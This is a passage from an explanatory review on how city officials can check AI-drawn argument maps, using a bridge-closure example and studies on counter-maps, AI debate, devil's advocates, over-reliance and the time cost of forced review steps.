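| Adding unrelated arguments doesn't change a ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Arguments in matching positions in a graph get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Two cases with the same graph get the same ratings | 25% | 64% |

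The graph made a significant difference on all five. The study used real argument graphs, but simple ones, with at most four arguments, no supporting links and no figures. The students who saw only text also had to work out for themselves which arguments conflicted, so some may have broken a principle only because they read the text differently from the researchers.

Following the principles isn't always good reasoning. The last two principles in the table require people to judge an argument by its position and ignore what it says. An official who knows the survey crew is careless should instead judge the argument by what it says. The principle about top ratings is also doubtful, since people can have good reasons to reject a claim that nobody has attacked. One set of arguments, about tennis, included the unchallenged claim that the sport's governing body should give young players more money,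 and a student might disagree with it.

Students who saw a graph were more likely to rate an argument highly when nothing attacked it, which suggests a risk for maps of AI advice. If the AI draws no objection to A1, an official may take that as a sign that the survey is sound, even though the AI may never have looked for a second survey.

Neither experiment flagged the premise the conclusion depends on most. A city could test such a flag by planting errors in practice maps, some in the flagged premise and some elsewhere. If officials who saw a flag on A3 found more of the errors there but missed more of those in A1 than officials who saw no flag, the flag would have shifted their attention without improving their review.

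## Does showing the opposing case beside the AI's argument help?

A counter-map, which argues for the opposite conclusion, can give the official a reason to think that A3, the premise that repairs can't finish in time, is false, which a flag on A3 doesn't do. The evidence on opposing cases comes from written arguments about science problems, debates between AIs, and older research on dissent in groups, so applying it to counter-maps is extrapolation.

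### A counter-map for the bridge

A person or an AI builds a counter-map by writing the best argument for the opposite conclusion, then marking the points where the two maps can't both be right. In this example, the disputed point is A3, and the probabilities are invented.

- The city should keep the old bridge open to lorries.
  - Line C (needs all four premises)
    - C1: A second repair crew is free this autumn. (0.8)
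    - C2: The steel for the repairs will arrive on time. (0.7)
    - C3: With that crew and steel, repairs will finish before the cracks reach the safety limit. (0.7)
    - C4: Lorries can use the bridge safely until then. (0.9)

| AI's map: close the bridge | Counter-map: keep it open |
|---|---|
| A1: The crack survey is accurate. | Not disputed |
| A2: The cracks will reach the safety limit within two years. | Not disputed |
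| **A3: Repairs cannot finish before then.** | **Disputed by C1, C2 and C3** |
| B1: A bypass opens by spring. | No reply |
| B2: Diverting lorries costs less than weekly inspections. | No reply |

The official can now ring the contractor about the crew and the steel. She can also see that the counter-map doesn't address line B, which may justify closure even if repairs finish in time. Without the two "no reply" rows, line C could look like a complete rebuttal.

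Lining up the maps also lets the official check the figures easily. C1, C2 and C3 together have a probability of about 0.39, and A3 has 0.6. The four claims can't all be true, so the two figures must not add up to more than 1, and their sum is about 0.99. If the AI had given C1, C2 and C3 a probability of 0.9 each, the total would be about 1.33, and the official would know that the AI had argued each side without reconciling them.

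An objection inside the AI's own map challenges one premise or link and needs no conclusion of its own. A counter-map has to contain a case for keeping the bridge open, so the official can judge whether that alternative is better. A counter-map also differs from a critic that argues on demand, such as a chatbot. The chatbot can reply to the official, but she may never ask it about the repair crew.

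### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have long tried to reduce bias by getting people to think about how they might be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments that did this with either explicit instructions or materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. These methods corrected people's judgments more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A counter-map resembles the materials, since it shows people the opposing case. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure were less swayed by it.

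The effects can be modest. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered two of the four ratings by about 0.3 of a standard deviation and had no significant effect on the other two. The two significant results depend on one-sided tests, which can detect only a change in the expected direction.

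Reading counter-arguments may work better than thinking of them. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 251 people false information, retracted it, and tested three ways of restoring their original opinions. Giving people counter-arguments had a very large effect, while asking them to explain why the opposite might be true had a medium effect and took more effort.

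This result favours showing the official a ready-made counter-map over providing an empty box for their own objections. But the information in that experiment was known to be false, so anything that made people less inclined to accept it counted as a success. Equally good arguments against a true claim might have made people just as reluctant to accept it. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) lists greater uncertainty as one way in which considering the opposite may work, so a counter-map could also make the official doubt good advice.

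### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Research on group decisions compares two ways of organizing dissent. A devil's advocate criticizes a plan, while dialectical inquiry sets a rival plan against it. A counter-map is closer to dialectical inquiry, but Cosier suggests that groups may get the same benefits without a rival plan.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that groups of managers made better decisions when they used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy than when they sought consensus, but accepted those decisions less readily. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better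 assumptions but took longer over their plans. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a list of objections might expose weak premises better than a full counter-map.

An official reviewing a map usually works alone. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Schwenk which found that individuals also made better judgments after hearing a devil's advocate. They add that the benefits of disagreement in teams disappear quickly as conflict intensifies. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a devil's advocate improved teams' decisions but increased personal conflict. An official comparing two diagrams on a screen is unlikely to face such conflict, but also misses the discussion that may have helped those teams.

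An opposing case may also help more when it is sincere. A researcher who studies dissent argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people think harder about an alternative when someone truly believes in it, partly because nobody can argue properly with a person who is pretending. An AI that writes a counter-map to its own recommendation is similarly playing a role.

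*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI that was right about 66% of the time. In some groups, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, challenging the AI's prediction and replying to what people said. These groups became significantly better at relying on the AI when they should. The improvement came mainly on cases like those in the AI's training data, not on those where its accuracy fell to 48%.

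When GPT-3.5 only asked critical questions at the start, the only effect was a marginal fall in underreliance. This suggests that the interactive critic's replies mattered, and a counter-map doesn't provide any. People who argued with the interactive critic rated their own performance lowest, although they performed best.

### Arguments for and against hard science answers

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for one answer over another, or for and against the same answer. Some designers would drop the AI's recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. In Tian and colleagues' house-price experiment, evidence of this kind swayed people almost as much as a direct recommendation.

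Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran the most direct test of two-sided explanations. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

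One group saw only the AI's answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the AI's full working text, a summary of it, arguments that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. A separate model wrote the arguments, with up to 250 words for each side. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Accepting answers at random would give a false trust of 50%.

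| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | False trust | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full working text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and so did people who saw the full working text. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones compared with showing nothing. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided format really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the full text, the two-sided format mainly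 made people more cautious, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones (67.7%, compared with 75% or 76%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses).

Palod and colleagues also write that the working text and the one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust. But by their own definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

The results were published without p-values or confidence intervals, but the percentages allow a rough check. Even if every judgment were independent, chance would produce a gap in false trust as large as the reported one (40.9% versus 47.3%) in about one experiment in three. The 11-point gap in accepting wrong answers between the two-sided and one-sided arguments is more promising, but chance would still produce a gap that large in about one experiment in eight.

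Caution also helps less when the AI is more reliable. If the AI were right on 80 problems in 100 and the rates in the table held, people would judge about 65 answers correctly when shown both sides and 69 when shown the full working text, compared with 80 if they accepted every answer.

Two-sided arguments seemed most useful to people who thought they could solve a problem with more time. They judged 64% of answers correctly when they saw both sides, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. People who said they already knew the solution scored lower with both sides (62%) than with only the answer (80%), but the 62% seems to come from only 13 judgments.

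The arguments against an answer were also weaker than a counter-map should be. For a calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly, they consisted of mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a number. They included no actual mistake from the solution and no case for a different answer. The equivalent for the bridge would be "the repair estimate could be wrong", whereas C1 is a claim the official can check.

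The closest test using argument maps is the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, in which the maps included points for and against each answer. No group saw a one-sided map, so the effect of the opposing points alone is unknown.

### Human judges of AI debates

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

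*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Each person gave an answer, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers on opposite sides, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

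The final 10-point gap was statistically significant, but the 896 sessions came from so few people that the evidence is probably weaker than the test suggests. Most of the benefit went to people with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing one adviser. For sceptics, the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a format closer to a counter-map, because people could only read the debate, not ask questions. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, after people read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after they talked to a single adviser.

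But the debate readers started below the 50% that guessing would give, so they had more room to improve. The gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with AIs. After reading, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other, but neither rise was statistically significant. Accuracy rose in all three groups that read debates, so debate probably helped, but perhaps by less than 16 points.

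Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results. In some, short debates didn't improve people's answers. In another, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. This suggests that a counter-map helps most when it contains facts the official doesn't have. The free repair crew is such a fact if the official hasn't spoken to the contractor.

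### When one side is plainly right

Two maps of the same size can make a one-sided question look evenly balanced. Average results from the debate experiments obscure this problem, because their single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that people were right 84% of the time when a lone adviser defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. After debates, they were right 70% of the time.

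If those rates held, a single adviser would lead to better decisions than a debate if it was right more than about 70% of the time. People might also trust a reliable adviser more, which would lower that threshold. For an AI whose advice is usually good, adding an equally forceful opposing case could make decisions worse on average, though it would still protect the city from some bad ones.

Showing both sides can make people much less likely to abandon a right answer. When a lone adviser argued against people who had started with the right answer, about half gave it up. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of single-adviser sessions and 9% of debates turned a correct answer into a wrong one. But a debate also exposes people to a persuasive case for a falsehood they might otherwise never have heard. Between 12% and 20% of those who began with the right answer gave it up during a debate,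 depending on how confident they were at the start.

In those debates, neither side had the AI's backing. An official looking at the bridge maps could know that the AI recommends closure and how sure it is, which is useful if the AI is usually right. The screen should therefore show which conclusion the AI recommends, even though this may anchor her. The counter-map should be only as long as its evidence justifies. If there were no second crew and no steel, it would be more honest to say that the AI had found no good case against A3 than to list four speculative premises.

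### Two maps from the same model

A model that draws both maps can make the same mistake in each. Both bridge maps depend on the crack survey, so the table marks A1 as "not disputed". The official might take this as confirmation, although neither map includes a check of the survey. Both maps also leave out whether the bypass can bear the weight of lorries.

Carro et al. and Rahman et al. each used a single model to argue both sides, and people's accuracy still improved. But they assigned one debater the true answer and the other the false one, so one side always argued for the right answer. In the bridge case, the truth might be in neither map, such as that the cracks are too shallow to matter.

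The counter-map may also be weaker than the map of the AI's own argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters argue more persuasively for what they already believe, at least when another AI judges them. A weak counter-map does little harm if the model is right about closure, but if the model is wrong, the official needs a strong counter-map and is likely to get a weak one.

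The city could assign the counter-map to a different model, or to an engineer with access to other documents. Asking another AI to choose between the maps is less promising. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

A full counter-map also roughly doubles the reading. The debates about COVID-19 took people around 11 minutes for each short claim, including time for asking questions. Lining up the maps should save the official some effort, because she can start with the one row in dispute. She should also check the other rows, since the crack survey in A1 could still be wrong.

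## What do these interventions cost reviewers, and when is the cost worth paying?

A counter-map roughly doubles the official's reading, and the other interventions burden her too. Most of the evidence on these burdens comes from picture tasks, writing tasks and predictions. Only Wang and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues measured any of them with argument maps.

### Five kinds of cost

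The simplest burden is time, which software can log. Another is workload, or how hard the task felt, which researchers measure by asking people to rate things like mental demand and frustration. Time and workload don't always rise together. In the picture puzzles used by Wang and colleagues, people who saw a map finished sooner than people who saw text, but rated their workload 0.94 points higher.

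A third drawback is that reviewers can dislike these interventions. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed in Communications of the ACM, expects people to abandon demanding systems in routine work, while professionals in medicine or law may tolerate them. Experiments don't test this well, because participants usually have to finish to get paid. But people don't always dislike extra steps. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, only one preferred having no question to answer, and seven called the version with a plain "Proceed" button the least useful.

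The other two drawbacks are that people reject some correct advice and pay less attention to whatever the display doesn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the second problem as an error of omission, in which people miss something because the aid didn't flag it.

Each table entry compares people who had the intervention with people who didn't. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance, and a blank means there is no comparable figure.

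| Intervention | Study | Time | Workload | Liking | Right advice lost | Attention elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map instead of text, verbal puzzles | Wang and colleagues | No longer | Up 0.53 points | Satisfaction down 0.76 points | About 3 points more rejected* | |
| Delay, click or answer first | Buçinca and colleagues | | No harder, but more complex | Slightly lower* | About 5 points fewer right picks* | |
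| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues | | No clear difference | 1 of 12 preferred no question | No clear difference | |
| Questions about the person's reasoning | Tian and colleagues | | Mental demand 3.89, up from 3.33 | 75 of 102 preferred a recommendation | 7.9 points more rejected | |
| Judgment first, student dropout | Spillner and colleagues | 16.4 minutes, up from 13.8 | | | | |
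| Judgment first, X-rays | Fogliato and colleagues | | | AI rated useful for 17% of images, down from 36% | 2 points fewer right answers* | |
| Confidence figure on each point | Villavicencio and colleagues | | | | | Less outside checking |
| Sensitivity display | None | | | | | |
| Arguments on both sides instead of one | Palod and colleagues | | | | About 7 points more rejected* | |

Using AI with extra steps can still be easier than working without AI. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the task's difficulty at 2.84 out of 5 with AI and a forcing step, and 3.66 without AI.

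### Why people check some advice and accept the rest

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) developed the effort account of overreliance, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain. They can accept the answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking clearly easier than doing the task alone.

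In their five experiments, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in trials. Its explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

- **Harder mazes:** The line didn't reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in the largest, where finding the way alone took the most work.
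- **Harder explanations:** People accepted more wrong answers when the path came as written directions, such as "left, up, right", than when it came as a line. The directions worked no better than giving no explanation.
- **Obvious errors:** When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
- **Higher pay:** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.
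- **The value of an explanation:** People could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for one with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for the line than for the written directions.

These results support the account well, but mazes are an unusually favorable test of it. Anyone who followed the line could see the mistake, whereas nothing on the bridge map would look wrong if A3, the premise that repairs can't finish in time, were false.

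Vasconcelos and colleagues also suspect that forcing steps work because they add to the effort of accepting the AI's answer.

### Advice that stops people looking

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) use a mathematical model to prove that even a perfectly rational person may gather less information after getting advice, and decide worse as a result. In the model, the decision maker knows exactly how reliable the AI is, sees its advice, chooses how much more information to pay for, and then acts.

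In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the patient is severely ill, in which case treatment is worth 3. There is a 30% chance of a mild illness, in which case it is worth 1, and a 60% chance that treatment would do harm, worth −3. Giving no treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor pays for tests first:

value of decisions 0.364 − cost of tests 0.244 = 0.120

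Now suppose an AI reveals whether the patient is severely ill, and nothing else. The doctor treats the severe cases. For everyone else, the chance that treatment would help is only one in three, so tests no longer seem worth their cost and the doctor treats none of them:

value of decisions 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, with no tests to pay for

The doctor is better off overall, because 0.300 is more than 0.120. But the decisions are about 18% worse, because the tests would have identified some of the mildly ill patients who needed treatment.

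Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen when there are three or more possible situations, but not when there are only two, such as a bridge being either safe or unsafe. The old bridge might be safe for normal traffic, safe only if lorries cross one at a time, or unsafe. An official who learns that normal traffic is too dangerous may close the bridge without finding out whether single lorries could cross. This saves her an afternoon's work, but the haulage firms have to pay for the detour. The model shows that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens.

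### Making a premise cheap to check

For argument maps, the maze results suggest that making a premise easier to check may help more than adding a question about it. A forced question about A3 slows the official down, but she still has to ring the contractor. If the map showed the contractor's finish date beside the date when the cracks should reach the safety limit, she could see a contradiction in seconds. The date should be on the map because most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened the sources they had. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a related study of data analysis, in which splitting a task into editable subgoals and assumptions made the AI's output easier to verify.

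A display can be easier to read without making people more accurate, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an AI that carries out tasks on the web. In the second study, which compared three displays, people found errors least often with a flowchart of the AI's process, and they liked it least. The third study tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the AI was right.

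The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real gain in accuracy. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the AI's process had seemed reasonable. A list of assumptions helps reviewers see what the AI took for granted, but gives them nothing to test those assumptions against.

In Chen and colleagues' model, making advice easier to interpret can make decisions worse, because people who understand it easily may stop looking for other information. So a designer who has to choose should work on the evidence for A3 before improving the wording of the box.

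### A break-even calculation

The city can compare costs and benefits by putting both in minutes of staff time. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a forced question cuts the acceptance of wrong advice by 15 percentage points and raises the rejection of right advice by 5. Accepting wrong advice costs the city 1,000 minutes to put right, and rejecting right advice costs 100. If *r* is the share of the AI's advice that is wrong, then:

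gain per map = *r* × 0.15 × 1,000 − (1 − *r*) × 0.05 × 100

| Share of advice that is wrong | Minutes saved on wrong advice | Minutes lost on right advice | Gain per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 2.5 | 72.5 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 3.75 | 33.75 |
| 10% | 15 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 4.95 | −3.45 |

The question is worth asking only if it takes no more time than the gain. If 10% of the advice is wrong, a five-minute question leaves the city 5.5 minutes better off per map, but a 15-minute question leaves it worse off. Even a question that took no time would do more harm than good if less than about 3.2% of the advice were wrong, as when only 1% is.

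The invented effects are close to those in the food experiment. Using the changes Tian and colleagues measured (12.7 and 7.9 points) and keeping the same invented costs raises the break-even point to about 5.9%.

The question can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, if the stakes are high enough. If accepting wrong advice led to a loss of 10,000 minutes instead of 1,000, it would be worth spending up to about 10 minutes per map on the question, even if only 1% of the advice were wrong. A city might reasonably require the question for advice about closing a bridge but skip it for advice about moving a bus stop.

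### Errors are more common in experiments

The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and a third of the puzzles that Wang and colleagues used. Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong, and explain that if an AI is nearly always right, people who trust everything do well and every format looks good. Frequent errors also make a study more practical, because if only 1% of advice were wrong, a participant would have to review about 100 maps to see one mistake.

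Showing participants many wrong AI answers and few right ones is a sensible way to test whether an intervention helps people catch errors. But it makes interventions look more worthwhile than they would be with a reliable AI, because participants have few chances to wrongly reject a right answer.

Pay may have the same effect. Wang and colleagues offered a 70-cent bonus for a correct answer on two of the problems where the AI was wrong, and 20 cents on the others. The maze experiments suggest that such rewards reduce overreliance. An official who has to sign the closure order may care more about being right than someone earning a 70-cent bonus, but she also has other work to do.

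Error rates in practice aren't always low. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that three AI systems wrote about medical appointments, and found one class of error in 15.4% of the notes. An error in a note needn't lead to a wrong treatment, so this figure isn't directly comparable to a share of wrong recommendations, but it shows that a city shouldn't assume its own rate is 1%.

Real errors may also be harder to notice than planted ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI that sometimes wrote faulty code. People readily identified faults that made a test fail, but when the code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and felt confident that they had checked. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

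If the forced question cuts acceptance of such hidden errors by only 5 percentage points instead of 15, the gain with 10% of advice wrong falls from 10.5 minutes to half a minute.

### The hundredth map

Most of these experiments took an hour or less, and none tested a forcing step on argument maps for weeks, so they can't show whether the step still works on the official's hundredth map.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) provides a way to separate the effect of a tool from the effect of getting used to it:

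total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is how the tool changes the decisions of reviewers who aren't used to it. The habituation effect is the change that comes from earlier use. Habituation can make reviewers give in to the tool more or less often. It can also change which decisions they give in on without changing how often they do so, so a steady rate doesn't prove that they are still paying attention.

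A city could measure both effects with three groups. One would see the question on every map, another would first see it on the hundredth map, and the third would never see it. The difference between the first two groups on the hundredth map would be the habituation effect.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described how people come to check its work less over time. One checked the AI's work closely at first but stopped after deciding that it did a good job. Another began checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. This suggests that an occasional practice map with a known error might restore some attention, though the interviews don't show how long the effect would last.

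*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings about chatbot risks in people's everyday use of ChatGPT and Claude. All participants went first without visible warnings and then with them, so changes in behaviour could also reflect different tasks or growing awareness of the study's purpose. The researchers call for longer trials to see whether people keep paying attention once the novelty wears off.

Some people expect reviewers to improve with practice, as people did with search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) disputes this comparison because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an AI agent asks them to authorize its actions as it works. The objection is weaker for argument maps, because a map doesn't change while the official evaluates it. She might learn where the AI tends to go wrong, especially if she finds out how earlier decisions turned out.

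When reviewers are short of time, each extra step on one map leaves less time for others. Time pressure also seems to reduce checking. In research by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, described in Communications of the ACM, people reported relying on AI more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject. An official therefore needs a check more when busy, despite having less time to complete it.

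The same article cites work led by Susanne Gaube showing that people with long experience in a field can distrust AI too much. A step that makes people reject more advice could make this problem worse, so experts may need a different kind of help.

### Asking the question only when it matters

The break-even calculation supports using demanding steps selectively. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective forcing steps for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

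Suppose that four of 100 maps are wrong and that a forced question takes four minutes. With the same invented figures as before, asking the question on every map loses the city 280 minutes overall. If software picks out ten maps, including three of the wrong ones, asking the question only on those saves 375 minutes. But if the software picks ten at random, the city loses 28 minutes on average.

Adding friction to only some maps therefore works only as well as the rule for choosing them. An AI's stated confidence is a poor guide if it is about as high for wrong steps as for right ones. The stakes are easier to judge, since the city knows before anyone opens the map that closing a bridge affects more people than moving a bus stop. The city could also add friction when the official's first judgment differs from the AI's, though this would miss mistakes they share.

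Selecting some maps for scrutiny also leaves the others with less. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that an AI flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target, depending on how many detectable errors the AI caught and how many flagged errors reviewers corrected. When staff also reviewed some unflagged cases, 24 to 27 jurisdictions reached it. The AI couldn't detect some types of error at all, so its flags would miss them however well it caught the rest. Although the study simulated payment checks, the same reasoning applies to maps, because the city can't learn what its flags miss if it never examines unflagged maps.

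### Are the people who defer most helped least?

Prompts may help people who already enjoy thinking but do little for those who accept whatever the AI proposes. Wang and colleagues' results on verbal problems and Tian and colleagues' results on house prices give this some support.

In the food experiment, however, people high in need for cognition deferred to the AI most, and they gained at least as much from forcing as people low in it. A low need-for-cognition score therefore doesn't always mean that someone defers to AI.

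Easier checking may spread the benefit more evenly. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected that the coloured line's benefit in the largest mazes would depend on people's need for cognition, but they found no evidence that it did. In the medium mazes, the line seemed to help people with a low need for cognition more, though this comparison was unplanned. Following a line takes little effort, so people who dislike effort may be willing to do it. If the same holds for argument maps, showing the contractor's finish date beside A3 would help the reviewers who are least likely to ring and ask.
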